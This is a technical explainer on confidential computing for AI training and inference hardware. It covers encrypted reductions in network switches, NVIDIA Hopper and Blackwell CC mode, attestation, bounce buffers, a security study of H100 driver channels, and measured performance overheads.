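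Multiplying by a shared factor hides much less than additive masking. Because both processes use the same factor, the switch can divide 2,752,512 by 7,864,320 and get 0.35, which is also 224 divided by 640. It can compute this ratio between two servers' gradients at every position, so with one server's gradients it could work out all the others. Chrapek and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme doesn't hide values across processes, and claim security only against an attacker who can feed chosen data to at most one process. An alternative version is more secure but loses precision, especially for values far from zero.

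The floating-point scheme has other limits:

- Its exponents have to wrap around instead of stopping at infinity, and they need two extra bits. Existing switches would need new arithmetic circuits or would have to emulate them in software.
- It can't represent infinity or "not a number", which training programs use to detect errors, and it replaces zero with the smallest available number.
- It loses some precision. With two extra bits per number, the loss is small. With none, the error grows by slightly less than a factor of ten. After 10 million encryptions and decryptions of 32-bit numbers, the average relative error was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, about as large as the gap between neighbouring numbers in that format.

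Chrapek and colleagues tested HEAR on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer, with up to 1,152 processes on 32 nodes. When summing whole numbers in 16 MiB messages, HEAR peaked at 9.5 GB/s per node, compared with 11.1 GB/s for the supercomputer's own software, and stayed around 80% of the native speed as they added nodes. For 16-byte messages between two processes, encryption added about 7% to the communication time. In simulated training, iterations took 31% longer for an image classifier whose only communication was all-reduce, and 3% to 17.5% longer for three other models, including GPT-3.

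These tests ran on CPUs, and the paper names no switch that did the adding. They measure the overhead of encryption but don't show how much of SHARP's advantage would remain. Masking would also take more CPU capacity today. One core of the test machine encrypted 9 GB/s and decrypted 18 GB/s, so masking a 400 Gb/s card's traffic in both directions would occupy about eight such cores. Newer CPUs are faster, though, and Chrapek and colleagues suggest doing the masking in hardware.

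Masking alone also can't detect tampering. In the example with 5, 12 and 7, a malicious switch could add 100 to the total, and the receivers would accept 124. HEAR suggests a homomorphic tag, which still works after the switch adds up the tags. To compute its tag, each process subtracts its ciphertext from a secret number and divides the result by a shared secret, modulo a prime.

For example, with the prime 17 and the shared secret 3, the ciphertexts 4 and 9 and the processes' secret numbers 10 and 5 give the tags 2 and 10. The switch adds the ciphertexts to get 13 and the tags to get 12. The receivers compute 13 + 12 × 3 = 49. The remainder after dividing by 17 is 15, which matches the sum of the secret numbers. If the switch had changed the 13 to 14, the remainder would have been 16, and the receivers would have noticed.

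A secure version of the tag needs a much larger prime. A 64-bit tag on each 32-bit number triples the traffic. A ring all-reduce with ordinary AES-GCM at most doubles the traffic and also detects tampering, so an operator would do better to use that. Chrapek and colleagues knew of no such tags for floating-point numbers.

### Can the switch be part of the protected system?

Another approach is to leave the data in plaintext and make the switch trustworthy by running its reductions inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip isolated from the machine's administrator. Chrapek and colleagues doubt that CPU-style isolation would be fast enough, because a processor has to flush some of its caches each time it enters or leaves the protected area. A dedicated reduction circuit that never runs other software might avoid this problem.

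In the Protected PCIe mode of its Hopper servers (H100 and H200), NVIDIA puts the switches inside the trust boundary, so eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips belong to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA says this mode drops NVLink encryption to improve performance, and that attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. A customer can therefore check the switches before trusting them with plaintext.

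Trusting the switch with plaintext is reasonable for NVSwitch chips in the same server as the GPUs, since one customer rents the whole server. It's harder to extend that trust to network switches, which serve many customers and whose administrators need access to their settings. Attestation could show that a switch runs the manufacturer's software, but that software usually includes port mirroring, so the manufacturer would also have to stop the administrator from mirroring a protected job. The customer would also have to check every switch in the reduction tree.

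### Which NVSwitch functions work under encryption

NVSwitch chips do reductions for the GPUs connected to them through a feature called NVLink SHARP. A program reserves a range of addresses, called a multicast object, that represents memory on several GPUs. When a GPU writes to one of these addresses, the switch copies the data to all of those GPUs. When a GPU reads from one, the switch fetches a value from each GPU and returns the sum.

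During reduction, the switch does floating-point arithmetic. According to NVIDIA, NCCL adds 8-bit floating-point numbers in a 16-bit format on systems with these switches. The switch therefore has to know the number format and convert the numbers, which it can't do with ciphertext.

Asad and Grunseid report from tests of eight B200s that CC mode blocks multicast over NVSwitch on Blackwell GPUs. One affected program was a fast all-reduce that also does the normalisation step that follows it, from FlashInfer, a library for serving language models. They had to switch it to a method without multicast.

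They don't say whether other reductions in NVSwitch still work, but most probably don't. NCCL sets up its NVSwitch reductions with the same multicast functions, and NVIDIA describes hardware multicast as a feature of NVLink SHARP. A program that can't create a multicast object has no address from which to read a sum.

Measured speeds don't show whether the switch still performs reductions in CC mode. On four B200s, NCCL's all-reduce ran at 185 GB/s without CC mode and 156 GB/s with it. Asad and Grunseid give the loss as 10%, but these figures imply 16%. All-to-all, which involves no additions, fell from 149 to 130 GB/s, or 13%. Encrypting NVLink slows both, and losing the switch's reductions should have slowed the all-reduce considerably more. However, NCCL may not have used the switch for reductions in either run. Their multi-GPU inference tests don't answer the question either, because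 SGLang, the serving software, used its own all-reduce, which worked the same way in both modes.

For Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA (2025) lists the functions that create multicast objects as unsupported both in CC mode with a single GPU and in Protected PCIe mode. Protected PCIe leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext and trusts the switches, so encryption can't be the reason multicast is unsupported in that mode. NVIDIA may have left the feature out because supporting it would mean securing the software that shares memory between GPUs, or because few customers asked for it.

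| Function | Hopper, Protected PCIe | Blackwell, several GPUs in CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink traffic | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Copies from one GPU to another | Supported | Work in tests |
| NCCL all-reduce | Possible without multicast | Works in tests; method not stated |
| NVSwitch multicast | Unsupported | Blocked |
| Reductions in NVSwitch | Probably unavailable | Probably unavailable |

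NVIDIA added multi-GPU encryption to Blackwell gradually. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user couldn't get NVLink to appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. The user was told that support would come in a later release, and later confirmed that eight B200s worked with the 590 series of drivers. NVIDIA might also restore multicast in a later release, but the switch would still have to read the data to perform reductions.

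Besides all-reduce, losing multicast affects small all-gathers, in which every GPU collects the others' data. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* uses multicast to speed these up. The release can also use NVSwitch reductions within a server as part of a larger operation across servers. A program that relies on these features will probably run more slowly in CC mode or fail.

The loss of in-switch reduction would be larger in a rack-scale system. NVIDIA claims that SHARP makes bandwidth use four times as efficient in its 72-GPU Blackwell racks. For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA promises a single security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them, at close to unencrypted speed. If that domain includes the switches, they could sum plaintext values without breaking NVIDIA's promise, as long as customers could verify the switches through attestation. A buyer who needs both encryption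 and in-switch reduction should ask NVIDIA whether the switches support both together.

### Ultra Ethernet and UALink

Ultra Ethernet has the same conflict, because its switches hold no keys, so they can't add up encrypted data. The first version of the standard doesn't define reductions in switches, and the consortium has left them for later work. Its members will have to choose between exempting reductions from the security layer and giving keys to selected switches.

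UALink, an industry standard for links between AI chips in the same group of racks, competes with NVLink. Its first version appeared in April 2025 with optional encryption, and the consortium has since worked on adding reductions in switches. If only the AI chips could decrypt the data, a UALink switch, like any other switch, would be unable to do reductions. A product could therefore truthfully advertise both features even if customers couldn't use them together.

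### What each choice costs

| Choice | What the switch can read | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the switch | Every server's array | The switch's administrator and manufacturer join the trust boundary |
| Mask whole numbers | Sizes and timing only | About 20% of throughput in HEAR's tests, conversion from floating point, no protection against tampering |
| Mask floating-point numbers | Ratios between servers' values | New switch hardware, some loss of precision, no protection against tampering |
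| Add in the GPUs | Sizes and timing only | Up to twice the all-reduce traffic, and more delay |

A company that trains on its own cluster can reasonably trust the switches, because the people who run them often run the servers too. It should then restrict port mirroring on the switches nearest the servers, which receive each server's gradients separately. A cloud customer that wants to keep its data from the cloud company gains little from encryption that ends at that company's switches. The safest choice for that customer is to add the gradients in the GPUs, and the slowdown is often tolerable. Based on NVIDIA's BERT result, training would take about 17% longer without SHARP.

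Masking would recover some of that, but only if it doesn't make the numbers much larger. Suppose communication takes 29% of training time with a ring, and masked reduction in switches runs at 80% of the speed of unmasked reduction. Training would be about 12% faster than with a ring if the masked numbers are no larger than the originals, but would take about 7% longer if 16-bit gradients have to become 32-bit integers. In either case, the switch could still alter the sums undetected.

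## What does confidential-computing mode close inside one server?

Confidential-computing (CC) mode prevents a server's administrator from reading a customer's weights in host memory, on PCIe or through the GPU's memory windows. The weights remain plaintext inside the GPU. On Hopper servers that combine all eight GPUs, NVLink traffic is plaintext too. Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic, but NVIDIA hasn't said publicly whether the NVSwitch chips can decrypt it. In tests on Blackwell, CC mode usually reduced serving speed by a few percent, and training steps took at least 11% longer.

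The GPU's CC mode requires a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD CPU, and the customer has to trust everything inside that machine, including the NVIDIA driver.

### How the GPU starts

A GPU in CC mode has to show that it runs genuine firmware before it receives any secrets. Nertney and Mandakolathur and Gu and colleagues describe the process, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The host sets the GPU to CC mode and resets it, because the setting takes effect only after a reset.
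2. A small security processor on the GPU starts from code that nobody can change, and checks NVIDIA's signature on the rest of its own firmware. Some boards carry a separate security chip that checks the signature as well.
3. The driver, inside the virtual machine, puts the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, into unprotected host memory. The GPU copies this firmware, checks its signature and runs it. The host could alter the firmware while it is in host memory, but the check would then fail.
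4. The driver and the GSP agree on a secret, from which both derive encryption keys.
5. Software in the virtual machine asks the GPU for an attestation report and checks it.
6. The virtual machine marks the GPU as ready, and the customer's programs can run.
7. When the customer has finished, the GPU deletes its keys and erases its memory before anyone else can use it.

A valid signature shows only that NVIDIA released the firmware, which could still be an old version with a known flaw. To catch this, the customer's software compares the GPU's attestation report with reference values from NVIDIA. The report contains 64 records with hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the GPU's firmware and settings. The key that signs the report depends on both a secret burned into the chip and the firmware the chip started with, so different firmware would produce a different key.

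The customer's software also checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates used to verify the report have been revoked. With attestation, the customer therefore doesn't have to trust the cloud company but still has to trust NVIDIA.

### 44 keys from one secret

The driver and the GSP agree on their secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same number without sending it. In a toy version, both sides know 3 and 17. The driver picks the secret 6, divides 3^6 by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The GSP picks the secret 7, divides 3^7 by 17 and sends the remainder, 11. The driver then raises 11 to the power of 6, and the GSP raises 15 to the power of 7. Both divide their result by 17 and get the same remainder, 8, which is their shared secret.

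The host can see the 15 and the 11. With numbers this small, it could find the secrets by trial and error, but real exchanges use numbers far too large for that. The host could also pose as the GPU and run its own exchange with the driver. To prevent this, the GPU signs its part of the exchange with a key whose certificate leads back to NVIDIA.

Gu and colleagues found that an H100 and its driver derive 44 keys from the shared secret:

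| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management commands, small memory copies, error reports | 6 |
| SEC2, a security processor | Work submission and commands to erase memory | 6 |
| Eight copy engines, which move data in bulk | Data going to and from the GPU | 32 |

Each copy engine has four keys, one per direction for the customer's programs and one per direction for the driver. A program that obtained its own keys therefore couldn't decrypt the driver's traffic.

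The driver and the GPU also count the messages they exchange and use the count to build AES-GCM's starting value. If the host records a message and sends it again later, the receiver's count has increased, so the tag doesn't match and the receiver rejects the message. Several streams of work can share one copy engine and its keys while keeping separate counts, so the design must prevent two streams from ever using the same starting value, perhaps by including a stream number in it. Gu and colleagues don't explain how it does this.

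### The protected region and the firewall

In CC mode the GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region, which holds the weights and activations. Once the GPU's compute units have used this region, they can't access any memory outside it, and any attempt causes an error. A faulty program therefore can't write plaintext weights to memory that the host can read. Data leaves the region through the copy engines or the GSP, which encrypt it first.

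A firewall on the PCIe side blocks the host's windows onto the protected region and hides most of the control registers. To see how much it hides, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the H100's whole 16 MB register range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, once with CC mode off and once with it on.

| What a read returned | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
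| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With CC mode on, only 1,042 reads returned a value. That is about 4 KB in total, too little to copy out a model at once, although the registers' contents may change over time. NVIDIA says some registers have to stay visible so that the host can manage the GPU, but it hasn't published what they all do. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to publish this. Their test covered only reads, and a register that returns zero might still accept writes.

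The firewall also applies to NVIDIA's own tools. CC mode turns off the performance counters that developers use to speed up their programs, because the counts could reveal what a program is doing. A separate development setting keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. A customer who handles real users' data should check that the GPU isn't in that setting.

### Bounce buffers

Devices can't read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, and normally that is the point. But the GPU needs the weights, so they pass through a bounce buffer, which is memory that the virtual machine shares with the host. Loading weights works like this:

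1. The customer's program reads the checkpoint into private memory, where the host sees only ciphertext.
2. The driver software encrypts a piece of the weights with AES-GCM and puts the result in the bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the piece over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the piece and writes it to the protected region as plaintext.

When Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the host, they counted 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each.

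Copies of the weights in host memory that an administrator could otherwise read, such as those in the page cache, are now in the virtual machine's encrypted memory:

| Place | What the host's administrator can read in CC mode |
|---|---|
| Weights and KV cache in the virtual machine's memory | Ciphertext |
| Bounce buffer | Ciphertext, plus some information about queues and timing |
| PCIe link to the GPU | Ciphertext |
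| GPU memory, through the PCIe windows | Nothing |
| Crash dumps | Plaintext, if the virtual machine writes them to an unencrypted disk |

A root user inside the virtual machine can still read everything, so CC mode doesn't protect the weights from the customer's own staff or from an intruder who breaks into the customer's software.

Bounce buffers are slow because the CPU does the encrypting. Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, measured about 3 GB/s between an Intel server and an H100. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s on newer Intel CPUs with a B200. Elsewhere in the same paper they give 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s without CC mode, and they don't reconcile the 10 and 3.5 GB/s figures. More threads don't help, because each GPU's encryption runs on a single core. With 16 threads, copying to the GPU slowed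 from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s.

At 10 GB/s, loading 140 GB of weights onto one B200 would take 14 seconds instead of about 3, which an operator can accept because it happens once. The delay matters more if the software moves data to and from host memory while it serves users. Fetching a 2.7 GB KV cache would take 0.27 seconds instead of 0.05, and a model with most of its experts in host memory would be delayed repeatedly. Yang and colleagues found that programs that let the GPU and CPU share one address space ran drastically slower, because the software encrypts each page of memory that moves between the two.

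The industry is replacing bounce buffers with two standards, TDISP and IDE. TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device into its protected system, so the device can read private memory directly. IDE encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this as an option for Blackwell if the CPU and any PCIe switch on the way support it. Most customers probably still use bounce buffers. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's 590 series of drivers supports only bounce buffers, and that Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption only in February 2026.

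### What the H100 study found

Bounce buffers are safe only if the software encrypts everything sensitive that it puts in them. NVIDIA wrote much of that software when the CPU and GPU could share memory freely, and had to revise it piece by piece. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University looked for pieces that NVIDIA had missed, and presented the results at the MLSys conference in 2026.

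They gave one H100 to a confidential virtual machine, added monitoring code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, and examined the shared memory from the host. They identified six paths between the CPU and the GPU:

| Path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Instructions from the driver, and replies | Contents encrypted; queue positions and message headers in plaintext |
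| Memory copies through the GSP | Small pieces of data | Contents encrypted; timing hints at size |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | Contents encrypted; a counter shows when a report arrives |
| Unified virtual memory | Commands that move pages between CPU and GPU | Most commands encrypted; the setup channel's queue in plaintext |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed memory | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
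| CUDA | The customer's weights, data and programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

Gu and colleagues matched 1,588 command types to their names, and report that a header on the command path showing a message in several parts can identify the command type with high accuracy. Someone who controls the host could also alter the queue positions, which might let them reorder, repeat or skip commands. The study doesn't demonstrate such an attack on a running model, and it's unclear how much of this the GPU would detect.

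The timing leak is small. Over the life of one virtual machine, the researchers recorded 4,394 copies through the GSP. Copies of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while 4,096-byte copies took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore tell a large copy from a small one but couldn't read the contents of either.

Several paths use semaphores, small values in memory that signal when a task has finished. On the scrubbing path, which erases GPU memory, the host can read and change them, so it could falsely signal to the driver that memory has been erased. The damage is probably limited, because one customer has the whole GPU, and the GPU erases its memory again before the next customer uses it. SEC2, the processor that does the scrubbing, can decrypt data but not encrypt it, which may be why NVIDIA left these signals in plaintext. NVIDIA has added two keys just for scrubbing in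 newer drivers, but one is still unused.

The channel that sets up unified virtual memory has the same weakness. Its queue is in plaintext, so the host could point the GPU at a forged list of commands. But the GPU should reject the list because genuine commands are signed. The channels that later carry the work have their queues in the protected region.

None of these leaks exposed weights or prompts. However, weights travel on the CUDA path, the one path Gu and colleagues couldn't resolve. They saw CUDA fetch the copy engines' keys and call an encryption library, but they could only infer what it encrypts. In Asad and Grunseid's test, the decryption calls covered 8.44 GiB, slightly more than the 8.25 GiB they had copied, which is consistent with the software encrypting all bulk data. Yang and colleagues also confirmed that AES-GCM in software protects transfers over PCIe.

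The weights almost certainly cross PCIe encrypted. It is less certain how CUDA protects smaller items, such as the settings and arguments it sends with each GPU program. These might reveal the model's architecture, and researchers outside NVIDIA can't easily check them. The results come from one GPU model and two driver versions. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA, so later drivers may differ.

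### NVLink on Hopper

When several GPUs share a model, they exchange activations over NVLink, and in some kinds of training they exchange weights too. NVIDIA's documentation for CC mode places both NVLink and the NVSwitch chips outside the trust boundary, so they must not handle plaintext. On Hopper, the copy engine has to encrypt the data. Gu and colleagues say this would require a key for each pair of GPUs. The sending GPU would encrypt the data into the small unprotected part of its memory, and the receiving GPU would copy it from there and decrypt it, so an NVSwitch would forward ciphertext.

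This design is slower because all traffic must pass through the copy engines instead of going straight from one GPU's compute units to another's memory. NVIDIA responded with Protected PCIe mode, which treats NVLink as trusted and sends plaintext over it, but keeps the encrypted bounce buffers between CPU and GPU. In NVIDIA's supported configurations, a Hopper customer now chooses between one GPU with everything outside it encrypted and all eight GPUs with plaintext between them.

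In Protected PCIe mode, plaintext never leaves the server, but it does leave the GPU package, crossing the circuit board to the switches and back. Gu and colleagues note that each H100 connects to all four NVSwitch chips, so an attacker who took over one would see roughly a quarter of the traffic. The mode relies on attestation, which checks the switches as well as the GPUs, to reveal a compromised switch.

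Attestation wouldn't reveal a probe on the circuit board. NVIDIA says it aims to resist interposers on buses "such as PCIe and DDR memory", but doesn't mention NVLink there. The GPU modules in these servers plug into connectors, so an interposer is conceivable, although it would have to keep up with very fast signals. If the model is only serving users, a thief would mostly collect activations. Operators take a larger risk if they use Protected PCIe mode for training that gathers weights across GPUs.

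### Who holds Blackwell's NVLink keys?

Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink, so the copy engines no longer limit the speed. The reply to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's forum said that this hardware runs at close to the link's full speed. NVIDIA described the eight-GPU version in its August 2025 white paper, but its release notes from that month listed the B200 only for virtual machines with a single GPU. Customers got the eight-GPU version later, with the 590 drivers.

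Performance tests support the claim that the encryption is in the link itself. Asad and Grunseid found that CC mode slowed copies between B200s by 11% to 12% when the copy engines made them and by 18% when the compute units did. The compute-unit copies, which on Hopper would have had to go through a copy engine, still ran at thousands of gigabytes per second across four GPUs.

None of this shows who holds the keys, and two designs are plausible. If only the GPUs hold them, the NVSwitch chips forward ciphertext, as they would with Hopper's copy engines. If each GPU instead shares a key with the switch, as in MACsec, the switch decrypts and re-encrypts all the traffic. Customers would see the same encrypted links and probably similar speeds with either design.

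The evidence suggests that only the GPUs hold the keys. NVIDIA's general rule for CC mode is that the switches must not have access to plaintext, and a switch that decrypted the data would break it. CC mode also blocks multicast through NVSwitch, which would make sense if the switch couldn't read the data. But this is weak evidence, because Hopper's Protected PCIe mode doesn't support multicast either, even though the switch has plaintext in that mode.

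The attestation process could give a customer a better clue about whether Blackwell's switches hold encryption keys. Protected PCIe mode checks the switches because they handle plaintext. If Blackwell's process requires no report from the switches, NVIDIA would have no sound basis for giving them keys. A published answer from NVIDIA would be better still.

| Mode | Who encrypts GPU-to-GPU traffic | What NVSwitch handles | GPUs per virtual machine |
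|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, CC mode | Copy engines, by design | Ciphertext | 1 in supported configurations |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Nobody | Plaintext | 8 |
| Blackwell, CC mode | NVLink hardware | Probably ciphertext; not documented | Up to 8 |
| Rubin, rack-scale | NVIDIA hasn't given details | Not documented | Up to 72 claimed |

### Rubin's rack-scale claims

CC mode needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. The 72-GPU Blackwell racks use NVIDIA's Grace CPU, and NVIDIA's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists confidential computing as not available on Grace but supported on its successor, Vera. A customer of a Grace-based rack therefore probably can't have the protection that a B200 server with Intel or AMD CPUs offers.

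NVIDIA presents its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as the first trusted execution environment that covers a whole rack. NVIDIA also offers what it calls confidential bare metal, in which a model's owner controls a dedicated machine with no virtual machine layer. The data centre's operator stays outside the trust boundary, which would suit an AI company that keeps its weights in another company's data centre.

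Press reports go a little further than NVIDIA's wording. VentureBeat writes that the rack encrypts every bus and the entire NVLink fabric, and SiliconANGLE (2026) writes that data is encrypted as it travels between GPUs and CPUs. NVIDIA's page describes a "unified security domain" that includes the interconnects. That could mean that the switches handle only ciphertext, or that the customer has to trust them, as in Protected PCIe mode. The difference matters more in a rack than in a server, because the cables and switches are easier to reach.

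Rubin would also need much faster encryption between the CPU and GPU, because that link carries up to 1.8 TB/s, about 180 times as much as Asad and Grunseid's bounce buffers. Software can't encrypt at that speed, so Rubin must either encrypt in hardware or leave the link in plaintext. No independent tests of CC mode on Rubin appear to be public.

### What CC mode costs on Blackwell

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid's June 2026 benchmark of a server with eight B200s and Intel CPUs. Their employer, Confidential.ai, benefits if confidential computing appears to have little overhead, but they changed only the CC settings between paired runs and published unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. They didn't test their security claims, including the claim that weights are encrypted in GPU memory, which NVIDIA hasn't confirmed for the B200.

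| Workload | Cost of CC mode |
|---|---|
| Copies between GPUs over NVLink | 11% to 18% slower |
| Serving an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU, unpatched software | 34% to 39% lower throughput |
| Serving a 72-billion-weight model on one GPU, patched software | Usually about 1% lower, 6.5% at worst |
| Serving a 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | 1.5% lower |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% lower |
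| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% lower |
| Training on eight GPUs in a 16-bit format | Steps take 11% to 13% longer |
| Training on eight GPUs in an 8-bit format | Steps take 24% longer |

NCCL's all-reduce was about 16% slower, a slowdown similar to that of the copies. Short messages between GPUs slow down more than long ones. The typical delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

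#### Work submission

CC mode slows serving partly because the CPU has to send the GPU its instructions through an encrypted channel. Starting one GPU program took 3.45 microseconds without CC mode and 15.7 with it. A language model may need almost 200 such starts for each step of generation, which adds more than 2 milliseconds. Without CC mode, a step may take only 4 or 5 milliseconds if the GPU is handling few requests.

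Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the whole sequence of GPU programs once and replaying it with a single instruction. Asad and Grunseid tested this on a synthetic model with 181 GPU program starts per step. Sending each program separately took 2,644 microseconds per step without CC mode and 6,358 with it. Replaying a recording took 2,500 without CC mode and 2,589 with it. They explain the slowdown by a delay of 12 microseconds per start, but that accounts for only about 60% of the extra time when programs were sent separately, so something else was also slowing those runs.

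The 34% to 39% loss has another cause. SGLang normally prepares the next step while the GPU's latest tokens are still being copied to the CPU. In CC mode, SGLang has to wait for the copy through the bounce buffer, so the GPU is idle between steps. With 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%.

NVIDIA and Confidential.ai both fixed this by moving the copy to a separate thread. The patched results come mostly from a larger model, whose longer steps would make any fixed delay a smaller share of the total time. However, Asad and Grunseid report that the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the speed without CC mode. A company that enables CC mode with ordinary software and loses a third of its speed should check for this patch before attributing the loss to the hardware.

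#### Encrypted NVLink

Better software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink, but the operator can reduce it by sending less data over the link. Using four GPUs instead of eight for the 229-billion-weight model halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput. With 1,024 tokens of input, longer answers also reduced the loss, from 14.4% at 256 tokens to 1.1% at 2,048. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to the prompt-reading stage, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data at once.

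These percentages vary between runs. For one setup, with 32 simultaneous requests and answers of 2,048 tokens, two single runs in the same paper gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. The median of repeated runs was 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another. The claimed loss of 1% to 3% for a well-configured system is fair for long answers, but the loss is likely to be larger for a service that reads long documents and gives one-line replies.

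Training loses more performance because it depends heavily on exchanges between GPUs. The 8-bit format loses the most because the GPUs spend less time computing, so communication takes up a larger share of each step.

#### NVIDIA's figures

In July 2026 NVIDIA published its own results for eight B300s and claimed that CC mode delivers up to 98% of normal performance. Its table for Qwen 3.5 covers 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The average loss was 3.9%, and only two combinations reached 98%. The largest loss, 7.5%, came with short prompts and 128 simultaneous requests.

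NVIDIA also left off an SGLang option that speeds up exchanges between GPUs in its baseline. An operator who uses that option and loses it in CC mode may see a larger performance drop. Both teams compared CC mode with an ordinary virtual machine, so neither measured any slowdown from moving from a bare machine to a virtual one.

NVIDIA's figures for serving on several GPUs roughly agree with Confidential.ai's. Both companies want customers to adopt CC mode, but they used different servers and models, so a loss of 1% to 8% is credible for well-configured software. Chrapek and colleagues measured losses in the same range, 4.4% to 7.5%, in their H100 tests.

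### AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs

NVIDIA has the most developed confidential-computing mode for AI chips. AMD makes CPUs that run confidential virtual machines and has published a design for connecting trusted devices to them, but it doesn't appear to document a comparable mode for customers of its Instinct GPUs. A company that serves models on Instinct should assume that the server's administrator can read the weights, unless AMD or the cloud provider shows otherwise.

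Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, but the first confidential GPUs it offered cloud customers were NVIDIA H100s paired with Intel CPUs, according to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*. TPUs don't yet support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1's blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Google runs a private AI service for its own products on TPUs inside what it calls enclaves, but that isn't the same as a mode customers can rent and verify themselves.

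If a company runs one model on several kinds of chip, turning on CC mode for its NVIDIA servers would protect only the copies of the weights on those servers. Anthropic, for example, uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, as the same blogger points out.

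## What happens to traffic between servers when confidential computing is on?

CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data going to another server has to pass through both servers' CPUs, which decrypt and re-encrypt it in software. On a B200 server, sending a 2.7 GB KV cache this way would take an estimated 0.3 to 1 second, compared with 0.05 seconds over a 400 Gb/s link that could reach the GPU directly. Two standards, TDISP and IDE, should eventually allow the network card to be included in the protected system, but support for them was incomplete in mid-2026.

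### Why encryption in the card comes too late

A network card can encrypt data only after receiving it as plaintext. That conflicts with confidential computing (CC) mode, which treats the card as untrusted because the host controls it.

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD's processors check every attempt by a device to access memory. The check lets devices use the pages that a virtual machine shares with the host, but blocks them from its private pages. Without this check, the hypervisor could order a device to read or overwrite private memory.

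When a confidential virtual machine sends a tensor through a network card that encrypts with MACsec, its software first copies the tensor to shared memory, because the card can't read private memory. The host can also read shared memory, so the cloud company can copy the tensor before the card encrypts it, though MACsec still protects the tensor from someone who taps the cable.

IPsec and PSP have the same problem when they run in the network card. With PSP, the sending software usually supplies the encryption key with each packet, so the host could probably read the key in shared memory as well.

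IPsec and TLS protect the data if they run in the virtual machine's own software, because the plaintext stays in private memory. CC mode doesn't set this up, so the customer's programs have to encrypt network traffic themselves. A customer who spreads a job over two confidential virtual machines with an ordinary communication library could therefore expose gradients to both hosts, even if every GPU passes attestation.

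### From GPU to GPU

NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with CC mode in its August 2025 release notes. Asad and Grunseid report the same for B200s in June 2026, with a newer driver. They describe a detour from GPU to CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and on to the other GPU. If the software protects the data all the way, a tensor going from server A to server B takes these steps:

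1. The GPU in server A encrypts the tensor with a key that it shares with its own virtual machine, and puts it in a bounce buffer.
2. The CPU in server A decrypts the tensor into private memory.
3. The same CPU encrypts it again, with a key that the two virtual machines share.
4. The operating system copies the ciphertext to shared memory, and the network card sends it.
5. The CPU in server B copies the ciphertext into private memory and decrypts it.
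6. The same CPU encrypts the tensor with a key that it shares with its own GPU, and puts it in a bounce buffer.
7. The GPU in server B fetches the tensor and decrypts it.

Data on this path is encrypted three times and decrypted three times. The CPUs do four of these six operations and the GPUs do two. If the path also has four cables with MACsec, the network cards and switches add four more encryptions and four more decryptions, but dedicated circuits handle those at full speed.

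Steps 2 and 3 exist because server B doesn't have the key that the GPU in server A used to encrypt the tensor. A different driver could forward the GPU's ciphertext and send the key separately, but the GPU's session key would then leave its own server.

### Estimated cost for a KV cache

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, so the times below are estimates based on their measurements inside one server. The estimates are for the case where a GPU sends the 2.7 GB KV cache of an 8,192-token conversation with Llama 3 70B, and one CPU core in each server handles the network encryption.

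| Stage | Assumed speed | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to CPU in server A | 10 GB/s | 0.27 s |
| Encryption for the network | 13.9 GB/s | 0.19 s |
| 400 Gb/s link | 50 GB/s | 0.05 s |
| Decryption in server B | 13.9 GB/s | 0.19 s |
| CPU to GPU in server B | 10 GB/s | 0.27 s |

If each stage waits for the previous one to finish, the transfer takes about 1 second, roughly 18 times as long as the link needs. If the software sends the cache in pieces so that the stages overlap, the slowest stage limits the speed and the transfer takes about 0.27 seconds, still five times as long as the link needs. With the lower figure of 3.5 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid give elsewhere, the range becomes 0.8 to 2 seconds.

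Adding network cards wouldn't increase throughput, because the limit applies to each GPU's encrypted channel. A server with eight B200s could move about 80 GB/s through all its channels combined, while eight 400 Gb/s cards could carry 400 GB/s.

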